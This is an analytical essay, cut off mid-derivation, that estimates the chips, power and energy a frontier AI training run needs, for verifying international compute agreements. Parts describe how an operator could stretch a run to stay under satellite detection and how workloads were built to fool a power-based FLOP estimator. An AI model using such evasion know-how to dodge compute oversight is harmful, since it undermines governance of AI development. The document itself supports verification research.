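# Minimum physical footprint of a frontier-scale AI training run

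## What a training run consists of and why its size matters to outside observers

A training run is the long computation that turns a large body of data into an AI model. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the run sets their values. Chips take in a batch of text, predict each next piece of it, measure how wrong the predictions were, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining produces a raw model that predicts text. Reinforcement learning then teaches that model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

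All of this happens in a building full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), stacked in cabinets called racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 GPUs, and its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that is the source of many public figures on training runs. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about 10 kilowatts. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. Fast network links join the racks because thousands of chips work on one model at once and have to keep combining their results. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for its model Grok 4.

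An outsider can observe the building, the cooling equipment beside it and perhaps the electricity it draws, but not the computation inside. These signs matter because several proposed international agreements would limit or ban AI training above a certain size, and each party would want to know whether others were running undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored ones, and finding hidden capacity that already exists. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, since small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

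### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's compute budget, C, is the total number of FLOP it uses. Grok 4's was about 5×10^26, or 5 followed by 26 zeros. The AI part of a 2024 iPad Pro's processor performs about 38 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training would have taken about 400,000 years at that pace.

Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. An H100 peaks at about 2×10^15 with 8-bit numbers and about half that with more precise 16-bit numbers. A budget in FLOP usually doesn't specify the number format, so two runs with the same C can need quite different amounts of chip time. Because chip generations differ in speed, analysts convert capacity into H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates from 8-bit speed. Nvidia's newer GB200, at about 5×10^15 FLOP per second, counts as two and a half H100s.

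No run reaches the peak speed of its chips, because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilisation, u, is the share of peak speed that goes to useful training work. Estimates for large runs often use u = 0.4.

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses, while facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and conversion losses. Dividing facility power by IT power gives the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. OpenAI's whole fleet stood at about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* interprets as peak IT power. The forecasting company FutureSearch uses Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.4 and estimates about 3.1 kilowatts of facility power for each Nvidia GB300 chip, which implies about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power. Peak PUE describes a site under its heaviest cooling load, so the average PUE over a long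 run should be lower.

### What frontier-scale means in late 2026

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is still the largest run in Epoch AI's published summary. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives this as a doubling every 5.2 months. If the size of the largest run had kept growing at this rate since Grok 4, it would be about 5×10^27 FLOP in December 2026.

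There is good reason to doubt that extrapolation. GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. Following it would have taken 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, as the publication Transformer noted, but OpenAI used less pretraining compute than it had for the previous model. The public evidence for 2026 consists of estimates and one partial disclosure, and most of it points to well below 5×10^27 FLOP.

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and dataset size, or the number of chips and the running time, Epoch AI calculates the computation budget from those. Otherwise it often infers the budget from scores on standard tests. When Epoch checked this approach against known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also get less accurate as training methods improve, because a newer model reaches the same score with less computation. The estimate for GPT-4, 2.1×10^25, is labelled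 "low-precision" even though it is based on hardware and running time.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The hardware OpenAI has described makes this plausible. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company had trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to a second-hand account on the Chinese gaming site 3DM (*GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万*, 2026). At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 GB200 chips would perform 10^27 FLOP in about two months.

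Anthropic's training budgets are much smaller. On December 4, 2026, the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The count includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

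A few runs may still be larger. An earlier forum estimate put Anthropic's largest 2026 model, Mythos 5, near 1.3×10^27 FLOP, assuming 200,000 H100s ran for three months. In a reply to backslashN, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov now tentatively estimates 3×10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, the public version of the same model. The older figure counts 8-bit operations and the newer one counts 16-bit operations, which take an H100 twice as long, so the estimated chip time fell by only about half. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

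A frontier-scale run in late 2026 therefore probably uses between a little under 10^26 and a little over 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4's figure of 5×10^26 FLOP is within that range and is better documented than most others near it.

### The thresholds a verifier would have to police

A verifier cares about the compute budgets that a law or agreement names, and these start far below the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in the US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration moved to rescind in May 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

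Proposals for international agreements use both lower and higher numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the numbers from four of them, all published in 2025: a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, the "pause button" regime of Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Law or proposal | Duties, monitoring or licensing from | Ban from |
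|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 FLOP |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

Some of these proposals also limit hardware. *A Narrow Path* would ban computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 5,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, and *Keep the Future Human* would ban speeds above 10^20, or about 50,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s. A speed limit directly restricts the size of a site, unlike a limit on total FLOP, which even a small site can reach if it runs for long enough.

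The 10^26 FLOP threshold looks less useful since Anthropic's disclosure. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't restrain its internal research. The developer would still need a lot of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10^25. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the change may affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

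backslashN reads the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on watching large clusters, since unmonitored ones may soon be big enough to train dangerous models, or may be already. Nesov's reply is that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5.0 needed 3×10^26 FLOP and this year's better methods cut the requirement threefold, a model of that strength still costs 10^26, and a stronger one costs more. That is a fair point about today's models, but it gives a verifier little comfort about next year's, because further improvements in method would lower the figure again.

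Lower thresholds also cover more runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The median may prove too high if other developers have economised on compute as Anthropic has. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

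### The smallest possible site and the sites companies build

The compute budget and the type of chip nearly fix the energy a training run uses. A chip performs a certain number of FLOP per joule of electricity, so 5×10^26 FLOP take about the same electricity whether 100,000 chips do the work or 10,000 of the same chips take ten times as long. The match is not exact, because utilisation and cooling overhead vary with the size and design of the site. Average power is energy divided by run duration, so the operator can reduce it by accepting a longer run. How small can a site be and still finish the run in a time its operator would accept? And would outsiders find a site of that size, given that satellite images reliably reveal data centers only above about 10 megawatts?

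Existing sites are a poor guide to that minimum because they can have far more capacity than a single run needs. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate, fifteen times what Grok 4 used. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all its sites at the end of 2025. Epoch AI points out that a developer with one million could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

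Companies want this capacity for much more than one final run. They also use it to serve customers and test ideas for the next model, and they want runs to finish quickly. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months. An operator who wants a single model and can wait has much less need for a giant site. Newer chips also reduce the space needed. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and fewer than 8,000 H100s can match their combined speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

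## From a compute budget to chips and megawatts

A few lines of arithmetic turn a compute budget into the size of a site. Start with one chip. Its peak speed is F FLOP per second and the share u of that goes to useful training, so in a run of T seconds it contributes F × u × T FLOP. The number of chips the operator needs is

N = C / (F × u × T)

Each chip accounts for p watts of IT power. This covers the chip itself, its share of the server it sits in, and its share of the network switches and storage that serve the whole cluster. Multiplying by PUE adds cooling and electrical losses and gives the facility power:

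P = N × p × PUE

Energy is power times duration. Substituting the first formula into the second and multiplying by T makes the duration cancel:

E = P × T = C × p × PUE / (F × u)

A longer training run spreads its energy use over more time but does not reduce the total. Metering a site for the whole run would therefore capture that total, however long the run took. A satellite image shows something closer to power, which a developer can lower by training for longer.

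The cancellation is approximate, because utilisation varies slightly with cluster size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 43% utilisation on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Utilisation fell because each group of chips had less work per step in the larger cluster. By the formula, the smaller cluster would use about 5% less energy for the same training.

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which applies the same formulas to possible national models for Brazil and Mexico, attributes a significant cut in total consumption to longer schedules. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas. The paper's highest peak load, 1.49 megawatts, is for A100 chips over 90 days, and its lowest, 0.41 megawatts, is for the newer H100s over 150 days. The chip differs as well as the schedule, and probably explains most of the saving.

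### A worked baseline

As an example, we use Grok 4's compute budget, C = 5×10^26 FLOP, and assume training on H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak 16-bit throughput as 989 trillion FLOP per second, which rounds to F = 10^15. (Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the chip count at the same utilisation.) We also assume a utilisation of u = 0.4 and facility power of p × PUE = 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

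- One chip does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5×10^21 over the run.
- Dividing the budget by that gives about 145,000 chips.
- At 1.3 kilowatts each, they draw 188 megawatts.
- Over 2,400 hours, that comes to about 450 gigawatt-hours.

The whole site's energy efficiency is F × u divided by 1,300 watts, or about 3×10^11 FLOP per joule. Extending the run to 200 days would reduce the requirement to 72,000 chips and 94 megawatts, but the run would still use 450 gigawatt-hours.

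Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest known AI data center by power, and Epoch AI puts its IT power at 1,037 megawatts. The baseline run needs about 157 megawatts, roughly a seventh of that.

For a 100-day run, the number of chips and the power they need are both proportional to the compute budget, C. A run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California and New York laws needs about 29,000 H100s and 38 megawatts. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs 2,900 H100s and 3.8 megawatts, which is below the roughly 10 megawatts a data center must draw for satellite images to reveal it reliably.

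### Where the 1.3 kilowatts come from

Power per chip is easy to get wrong because manufacturers publish ratings, and chips in use draw less. An H100's thermal design power, the heat its cooling system must be able to remove, is 700 watts. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI wrote for the electricity industry's research institute, puts the rating of a standard server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. In a large cluster, the figure is about 1,500 watts per chip, which fits the 150 megawatts that xAI's Memphis site drew for 100,000 chips.

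Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, compared the server rating with power readings from an eight-chip server at Brookhaven National Laboratory and published benchmark data from clusters of up to 64 such servers. The most demanding jobs averaged 76% of the rating. A single server training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 7.79 kilowatts, and a 64-server cluster training a GPT-3-sized model averaged 7.67 kilowatts per server. A stress test that pushed every processor to its limit reached only 8.4 kilowatts. Estimates based on the rating missed the measured power by 27–37%, while their model, fitted to the measurements, missed by about 11%. The jobs were short, the longest language-model one lasting eight hours, but there is no obvious reason why a run of months would draw much more power per server.

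So a working server uses about 0.97 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for switches and other shared equipment, which brings p to about 1.1 kilowatts. It takes the 14% from Nvidia's design for the newer GB200. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

A second estimate starts from the chips. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) recorded each GPU's power draw at sub-second intervals while the Allen Institute for AI trained its open Olmo 3 models. They multiplied the GPU power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the IT equipment, then by the data center's PUE of 1.2. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million H100-hours and 1,423 megawatt-hours, an average of 1.36 kilowatts per chip. The two estimates are not fully independent, since the factor of 1.74 also comes from Epoch AI and includes the same 14%, but both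 start from measured power and they agree to within a few percent.

A constant p suits pretraining, where the chips work steadily, better than reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs generated practice answers at about 600 watts each, while the group that updated the model spent around three quarters of its time waiting and drew only 130–220 watts. A run with much of this waiting has a lower average power per chip but needs more chip-hours for the same FLOP.

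### How far the assumptions move the result

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the budget, the chip and the 100 days fixed. It treats the 1.3 kilowatts as p = 1.08 kilowatts multiplied by a PUE of 1.2.

| Case | Chips | Average facility power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 145,000 | 188 MW | 450 GWh |
| Utilisation 0.30 | 193,000 | 251 MW | 600 GWh |
| Utilisation 0.55 | 105,000 | 137 MW | 330 GWh |
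| PUE 1.1 | 145,000 | 172 MW | 415 GWh |
| PUE 1.4 | 145,000 | 219 MW | 525 GWh |
| 10% of time lost to failures | 161,000 | up to 209 MW | up to 500 GWh |

Utilisation matters most. EPRI gives 30–40% as typical of large runs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults in large clusters, reports that ByteDance's MegaScale system achieved 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs, which is close to the higher value in the table. The table overstates the effect of utilisation, because a chip waiting for data draws less power than one that is calculating, but EPRI expects this to be minor. Utilisation also varies within a run. Meta's engineers saw throughput vary by 1–2% over the day because midday heat slowed the chips.

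PUE affects the power a run needs but not the number of chips. EPRI reports a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centers, with Google averaging 1.1. Ordinary data centers are less efficient, and the industry average was 1.55 in 2022. The table's 1.4 is Epoch AI's peak figure, and only a fairly inefficient site would average 1.4 over a whole run.

The calculation also needs a term for failures. Training is synchronous, so all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next, and one broken GPU can force the whole job to restart. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, and attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automatic recovery still kept training productive more than 90% of the time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a later ByteDance system, ByteRobust, that reached 97% over three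 months on 9,600 GPUs.

Multiplying F × u × T by the productive share of the time accounts for this. At 90%, the operator needs 161,000 chips to finish in 100 days, or can keep the original 145,000 and finish in 111. The energy rises by 11% at most. It rises by only about 3% if the servers sit idle during every interruption, since Newkirk and colleagues measured 1.8 kilowatts for an idle server, less than a quarter of its draw in training. The actual increase is between these figures, because after a crash the chips repeat, at full power, the work they did since the last saved copy of the model. Some published utilisation figures already include this loss because they divide by all the elapsed time, including the interruptions, and those need no further correction.

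If all the unfavourable assumptions hold, the run draws about 325 megawatts. With high utilisation, a PUE of 1.1 and 97% productive time, it draws about 130 megawatts. An outside analyst who knew the exact budget, chip and duration would still be uncertain about the power draw by a factor of 2.5.

### Peak, average and installed power

The baseline's 188 megawatts is an average over the run. Peak power is the most the site draws at any moment. Installed power, or capacity, is what its electrical and cooling equipment can support. People often mix up these three measures when they publish figures. EPRI uses a training run's "power demand" to mean the data center's peak power, and it warns that a site with 100 megawatts of capacity probably won't use that much around the clock.

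Epoch AI estimates that data centers draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. It also finds that facility power is 20–50% higher than IT power. The 96 sites in its database total 19.6 gigawatts of facility power and 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, a ratio of 1.3.

By that rule, a site that averages 188 megawatts has a capacity of between 235 and 313 megawatts. A site used only for one pretraining run should be near the bottom of this range or a little below it, since its chips are rarely idle. EPRI's figure of 1,500 watts per H100 gives 217 megawatts for 145,000 chips. Epoch AI's more cautious method multiplies the chip's rating by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for peak PUE, which gives 1.7 kilowatts per chip and 247 megawatts in total.

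A verifier should choose between these numbers based on the evidence available. Engineers size transformers and chillers for peak load, so counting chillers in a satellite image gives an estimate of installed power. A heat measurement or an electricity bill shows what the site actually used. Using installed power as the average in the energy formula would overestimate the possible training by 15–30% for a dedicated site, and by more for one that is often idle.

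Power draw can also swing quickly around its average. Thousands of GPUs pause together when they save a copy of the model or wait for one another's results, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes jumps "on the order of tens of megawatts" across the data center. Newkirk and colleagues' figures make this plausible. If 2,048 servers fell from 7.8 kilowatts each to their idle draw at once, the load would drop by about 12 megawatts.

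### Checks against real runs

Llama 3.1-405B is the best test because Meta published both its compute budget and the hardware it used. The budget was 3.8×10^25 FLOP. This figure doesn't depend on the hardware, since it comes from multiplying about six operations by 405 billion parameters and some 15 trillion tokens of training text. Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100s, each doing about 400 trillion useful FLOP per second, the same as the baseline's F × u.

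The formula gives 67 days, or 26.4 million chip-hours. Meta lists 30.84 million, 17% more. If failures waste 10% of the time, the prediction rises to 29.3 million, within 5% of Meta's figure. Meta's chip-hours would take 78 days with all 16,384 chips, but EPRI gives the duration as 90 days. The run used "up to" 16,384 chips, so an average of about 14,300 would explain the difference.

At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the run would have drawn about 21 megawatts and used 40 gigawatt-hours. The Llama case confirms the chip-hours well but the power draw only indirectly, because Meta has not published a meter reading. Meta counts each chip at its 700-watt rating, which gives 21.6 gigawatt-hours before cooling. Morrison and colleagues point out that this assumes every GPU ran at full power throughout. It also leaves out the rest of the server, which is the larger error.

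A utilisation of u = 0.4 can be optimistic for a less polished run. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open 70-billion-parameter model that a Swiss team trained with 6.74×10^24 FLOP at the national supercomputing centre, using Nvidia modules whose GPU has about the same peak speed as an H100. At 40% utilisation, this should take 4.7 million chip-hours. The main run took around 6 million, excluding failures and downtime, which is 31% utilisation. The team estimates that a realistic schedule with these overheads would be 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which is 21% utilisation. An organisation without a leading laboratory's engineers may need nearly twice as many chips as the baseline, which would make its site easier to find.

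Frontier runs since Llama 3 offer weaker tests of the formula, because analysts often calculate undisclosed compute budgets from chips, utilisation and time. EPRI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 used roughly 4×10^26 FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s over around 120 days. The formula gives 116 days, but this agreement shows little more than that the figures are consistent with one another.

Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs now exceed 100 megawatts at peak, and EPRI gives a peak range of 100–150 megawatts for 2025. If Grok 4 used 100,000 H100s at the baseline's efficiency, its training took 145 days and drew an average of 130 megawatts, with a peak of about 150. The baseline is above EPRI's range because it fits the same compute budget into 100 days. It isn't certain how many chips xAI used for Grok 4, as the Memphis site had doubled to 200,000 by mid-2025. EPRI also estimates that the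 Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on around 3 megawatts, with about a tenth of Llama 3's compute.

### Running the calculation backwards

A verifier would like to go the other way, from power to FLOP. One researcher has tried this on a workstation with two linked V100s, an Nvidia chip several generations old, to estimate how much training the machine had done without looking at the code. The estimate was based on each GPU's power draw, how busy its memory was, and how much data passed between the two chips.

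The researcher wrote a script that imitates the training of a language model on random text, and ran it in 91 configurations that varied the size and shape of the model. Three did not keep the GPUs at least 80% busy, so the researcher dropped them and ran the remaining 88 ten times each. A software tool calculated the true FLOP count from the matrix sizes. To estimate FLOP from energy use, the estimator took the energy used above the idle level, subtracted amounts for memory traffic, traffic between chips and fixed overhead, and divided the rest by the expected energy per trillion FLOP. The researcher set these constants using two thirds of the configurations and tested them on the other third, over 200 random splits.

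The median error was 15.1%. It fell to 12.9% when the researcher used only the power readings, without memory or traffic. A small neural network that used all three signals reached 10.4%. For ordinary training on a known machine, then, power readings provide most of the information needed for the estimate, as the energy formula implies.

The researcher then designed workloads to mislead the estimator, as a cheating developer might. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case the estimator missed 41% of the FLOP, so a run of 1.7×10^26 would have passed as one of 10^26. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks, and a well-funded adversary would probably find better ones. The tests also covered only two chips, whereas in a cluster of thousands the network uses some of the power and failures interrupt the work.

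The larger obstacle for an outside verifier is access to the machine. The power readings came from sensors on the GPUs, read by software running on the machine, and the constants came from running known workloads on the same hardware. A utility meter at the site boundary provides neither, and its reading also includes cooling and every other job in the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inferring what chips are doing from power consumption alone is likely to be difficult if a government is trying to deceive the verifier, but that temporary access to the code could make it feasible.

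Metering a site's electricity could still set an upper limit on the compute used there. Suppose a site holds only H100s and used 45 gigawatt-hours in a year. Even at 55% utilisation, the formula gives about 7×10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, too little for a run of 10^26 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same electricity could cover 1.4×10^26 FLOP, and newer chips would raise the limit further. The verifier would therefore have to know what hardware is inside, and Scher and Thiergart suggest sending inspectors to count the chips.

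## How far a longer run lowers the power

The baseline run uses 450 gigawatt-hours, so it needs 188 megawatts to finish in 100 days (P = E / T). Stretching the run to a year lowers the power to about 52 megawatts and the number of H100s from 145,000 to 40,000. Over two years, the power falls to 26 megawatts.

Each halving of the power costs twice as much extra time as the one before.

| Run duration | H100s | Average facility power | Extra time for this halving |
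|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 145,000 | 188 MW | – |
| 200 days | 72,000 | 94 MW | 100 days |
| 400 days | 36,000 | 47 MW | 200 days |
| 800 days | 18,000 | 24 MW | 400 days |
| 1,600 days | 9,000 | 12 MW | 800 days |

Adding one day to a 100-day run lowers its power by nearly 2 megawatts, but adding a day to a two-year run lowers it by 0.035 megawatts, which is what 27 chips draw. A run would have to last more than five years to bring its power down to 10 megawatts, roughly the limit of reliable detection by satellite.

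In principle, an operator can keep moving down this table, lengthening the run to lower the power, until they have a reason to finish sooner.

### How long companies train

Training runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), according to an Epoch AI analysis of 38 language models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. Another Epoch AI analysis, which starts in 2018, puts the growth at 1.53-fold a year. Over the same period, the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, so longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute.

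Longer runs have already slowed the growth in power. In the analysis that starts in 2018, compute per run grew about 4.2-fold a year, while chips became roughly 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year. Had runs stayed the same length, their power would have tripled annually. With longer runs, it should have about doubled each year, which matches the growth rate that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for frontier models as of 2025.

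Even so, frontier runs are short. Llama 3.1-405B took up to 90 days and Grok 3 around 120. A November 2026 forum comment by gw, in *gw's Shortform*, says outside estimates of the largest runs are usually three to four months. Runs of this length are near the top of the table, where an operator could still halve the power by training for another three or four months.

### The longest run worth starting

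The best-known answer comes from *The longest training run*, a 2022 Epoch AI report by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts a very long run today will end up with a weaker model than one who starts later with better chips and methods and finishes on the same day.

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum of money and a deadline D. The developer buys chips at some time s, starts training at once and runs until the deadline. The amount of computing speed that the money buys grows exponentially, as e^(gs), where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. (For something that doubles every year, g is 0.69.) The run lasts D − s years, so the total compute is proportional to

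e^(gs) × (D − s)

Starting later makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. To find the best start, take the derivative with respect to s and set it to zero:

e^(gs) × [g × (D − s) − 1] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be zero, which gives a best run length of D − s = 1/g. This length depends only on the rate of progress, g, and not on the budget, the deadline or the current speed of chips.

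When several things improve at once, their growth factors multiply, so their values of g add. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling of hardware performance per dollar every 2.46 years, a 44-fold improvement in training methods over seven years, and a doubling of training compute every 6.3 months. They subtracted hardware progress from the growth in compute to get the growth in budgets.

| What improves while the developer waits (2022 inputs) | g per year | Best run length |
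|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.55 years |
| Hardware and training methods | 0.82 | 1.22 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| All three | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The report's headline limit of 14 to 15 months is for the case where both hardware and training methods improve. According to the report, even this limit was probably too long, because its figure for training methods came from image recognition before 2020 and language models seemed to be improving faster.

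Epoch AI later updated that case. With training methods improving 3-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold, g is 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). If run lengths grow 1.4-fold a year, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the largest runs now take only three to four months, they would reach it in 2029 or just after, at the late end of that interval. Once run lengths stop growing, developers who want more compute will have to add chips, and therefore power, faster.

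Hardware has improved a little faster than the update assumed. Epoch AI now finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with an interval of 36% to 66%. Raising the yearly growth factor from 1.35 to 1.49 shortens the best run from 8.6 to 8.0 months. Across the whole interval, the best run only varies between 7.5 and 8.5 months.

Training methods matter much more, since they make up nearly three quarters of g. Epoch AI's range for their improvement is 2-fold to 6-fold a year, which with the new hardware figure gives a sensible run of 11 months at the slow end and 5.5 at the fast end. Progress may also have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from OpenAI's published measurements that its base models' ability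 to predict a fixed set of text improved about seven times faster from early 2026 than in 2022–2025. If that reflects a lasting rise in the pace of research, the sensible run is now shorter than eight months. But gw thinks OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved to larger runs. A one-off catch-up like that would not change the sensible run length much. The data can't yet separate the two explanations, and under either one, larger runs account for part of the improvement.

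Accounting for growing budgets shortens the estimate further. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, includes spending growth of 3.5-fold a year and gets about 4.5 months. Epoch AI left budget growth out of its update because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run instead of delaying the start until the money arrives.

These limits are not sharp, because a run slightly longer or shorter than the best length loses little compute. According to the formula, a run of twice the best length still delivers 74% of the maximum effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the training method) by the same deadline, and a run of half the length delivers 82%. With the updated figures, a developer who trained for 16 months instead of eight would therefore lose about a quarter of the effective compute. That loss would matter a great deal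 to a company in a close race, but it might not to someone with another reason to prefer a small site.

### The evidence against the model

Developers probably don't plan runs by trading length against better hardware. A researcher working with Epoch AI staff in 2023 tested the model on records of past training runs, using the 95 of 746 that had enough information. If developers did make this trade, they should mostly have used recent chips, and within any one year the longer runs should have used less cost-effective ones. Neither pattern appeared. The average run used a GPU released two and a half years earlier, which offered about half the performance per dollar available at the time. Run length and hardware quality were unrelated in every year except 2016, which had only four runs.

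The researcher also found that longer runs delivered much more compute per dollar of chips. This is almost true by definition, since compute per dollar is hardware quality multiplied by time, and the runs ranged from hours to months. But it suggests that most developers could have gotten more compute for their money by training longer, and chose not to. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group that trains language models, said they paid little attention to future hardware when planning runs because they couldn't predict it.

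Some of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. Chips improve in steps, with a new generation every one to two years, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually end up with the same chips. In Epoch AI's price data, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge these steps and expect them to shift the best run length by a few months.

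Chips also keep their value when a run ends, because the owner can use them for the next run or rent them out. Buying many chips late and training briefly therefore costs less than it does in the model. Sevilla and colleagues concede that their model doesn't apply to rented chips. A customer who needs a small part of a cloud company's capacity should wait as long as possible and then train quickly on a very large number of chips.

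The test is weak evidence about frontier runs. Even its subset of large runs included some as small as 10^20 FLOP, one five-millionth of Grok 4's budget, and a university group using GPUs it already owns has little reason to time its purchases. A company spending billions of dollars on new chips has more reason to, although it may care even more about reaching the market first. One of Epoch AI's researchers has since said that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later.

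The model has held up better as an upper limit on run length than as a description of actual runs. The longest run in the dataset lasted six months, which exceeds only the shortest of the limits Epoch AI proposed at the time. The main sources of error in the model are renting, reusing chips and racing to release, which all favour shorter runs than the formula gives. About eight months therefore still looks like a reasonable upper limit for a company competing at the frontier. At that length, the baseline run would need about 75 megawatts on H100s.

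A more serious objection to using this limit to judge whether an agreement is verifiable is that the limit assumes developers are competing. Sevilla and colleagues considered the complaint that many researchers have no fixed deadline and are happy to wait. They replied that competition has the same effect as a deadline, since the most compute-intensive model in any quarter will come from whichever laboratory started its run closest to the optimal length of time beforehand. That seems right for companies trying to lead, but an operator who wants one model above a banned threshold doesn't need to beat competitors and could train for longer.

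### An operator who is short of power

Epoch AI modeled how to get the most compute from a fixed budget by a deadline. An operator who must keep a site small has a fixed power supply instead, may have plenty of money, and wants to finish as soon as possible. Our own derivation below uses the same kind of argument for this case, with energy efficiency in place of price.

Suppose a run would take T₀ years if it started today on the best available chips, at the most power the site can use. If chips deliver e^(gs) times as many FLOP per joule s years from now, a run that starts then takes T₀ × e^(−gs) years. Counting the wait, it finishes after

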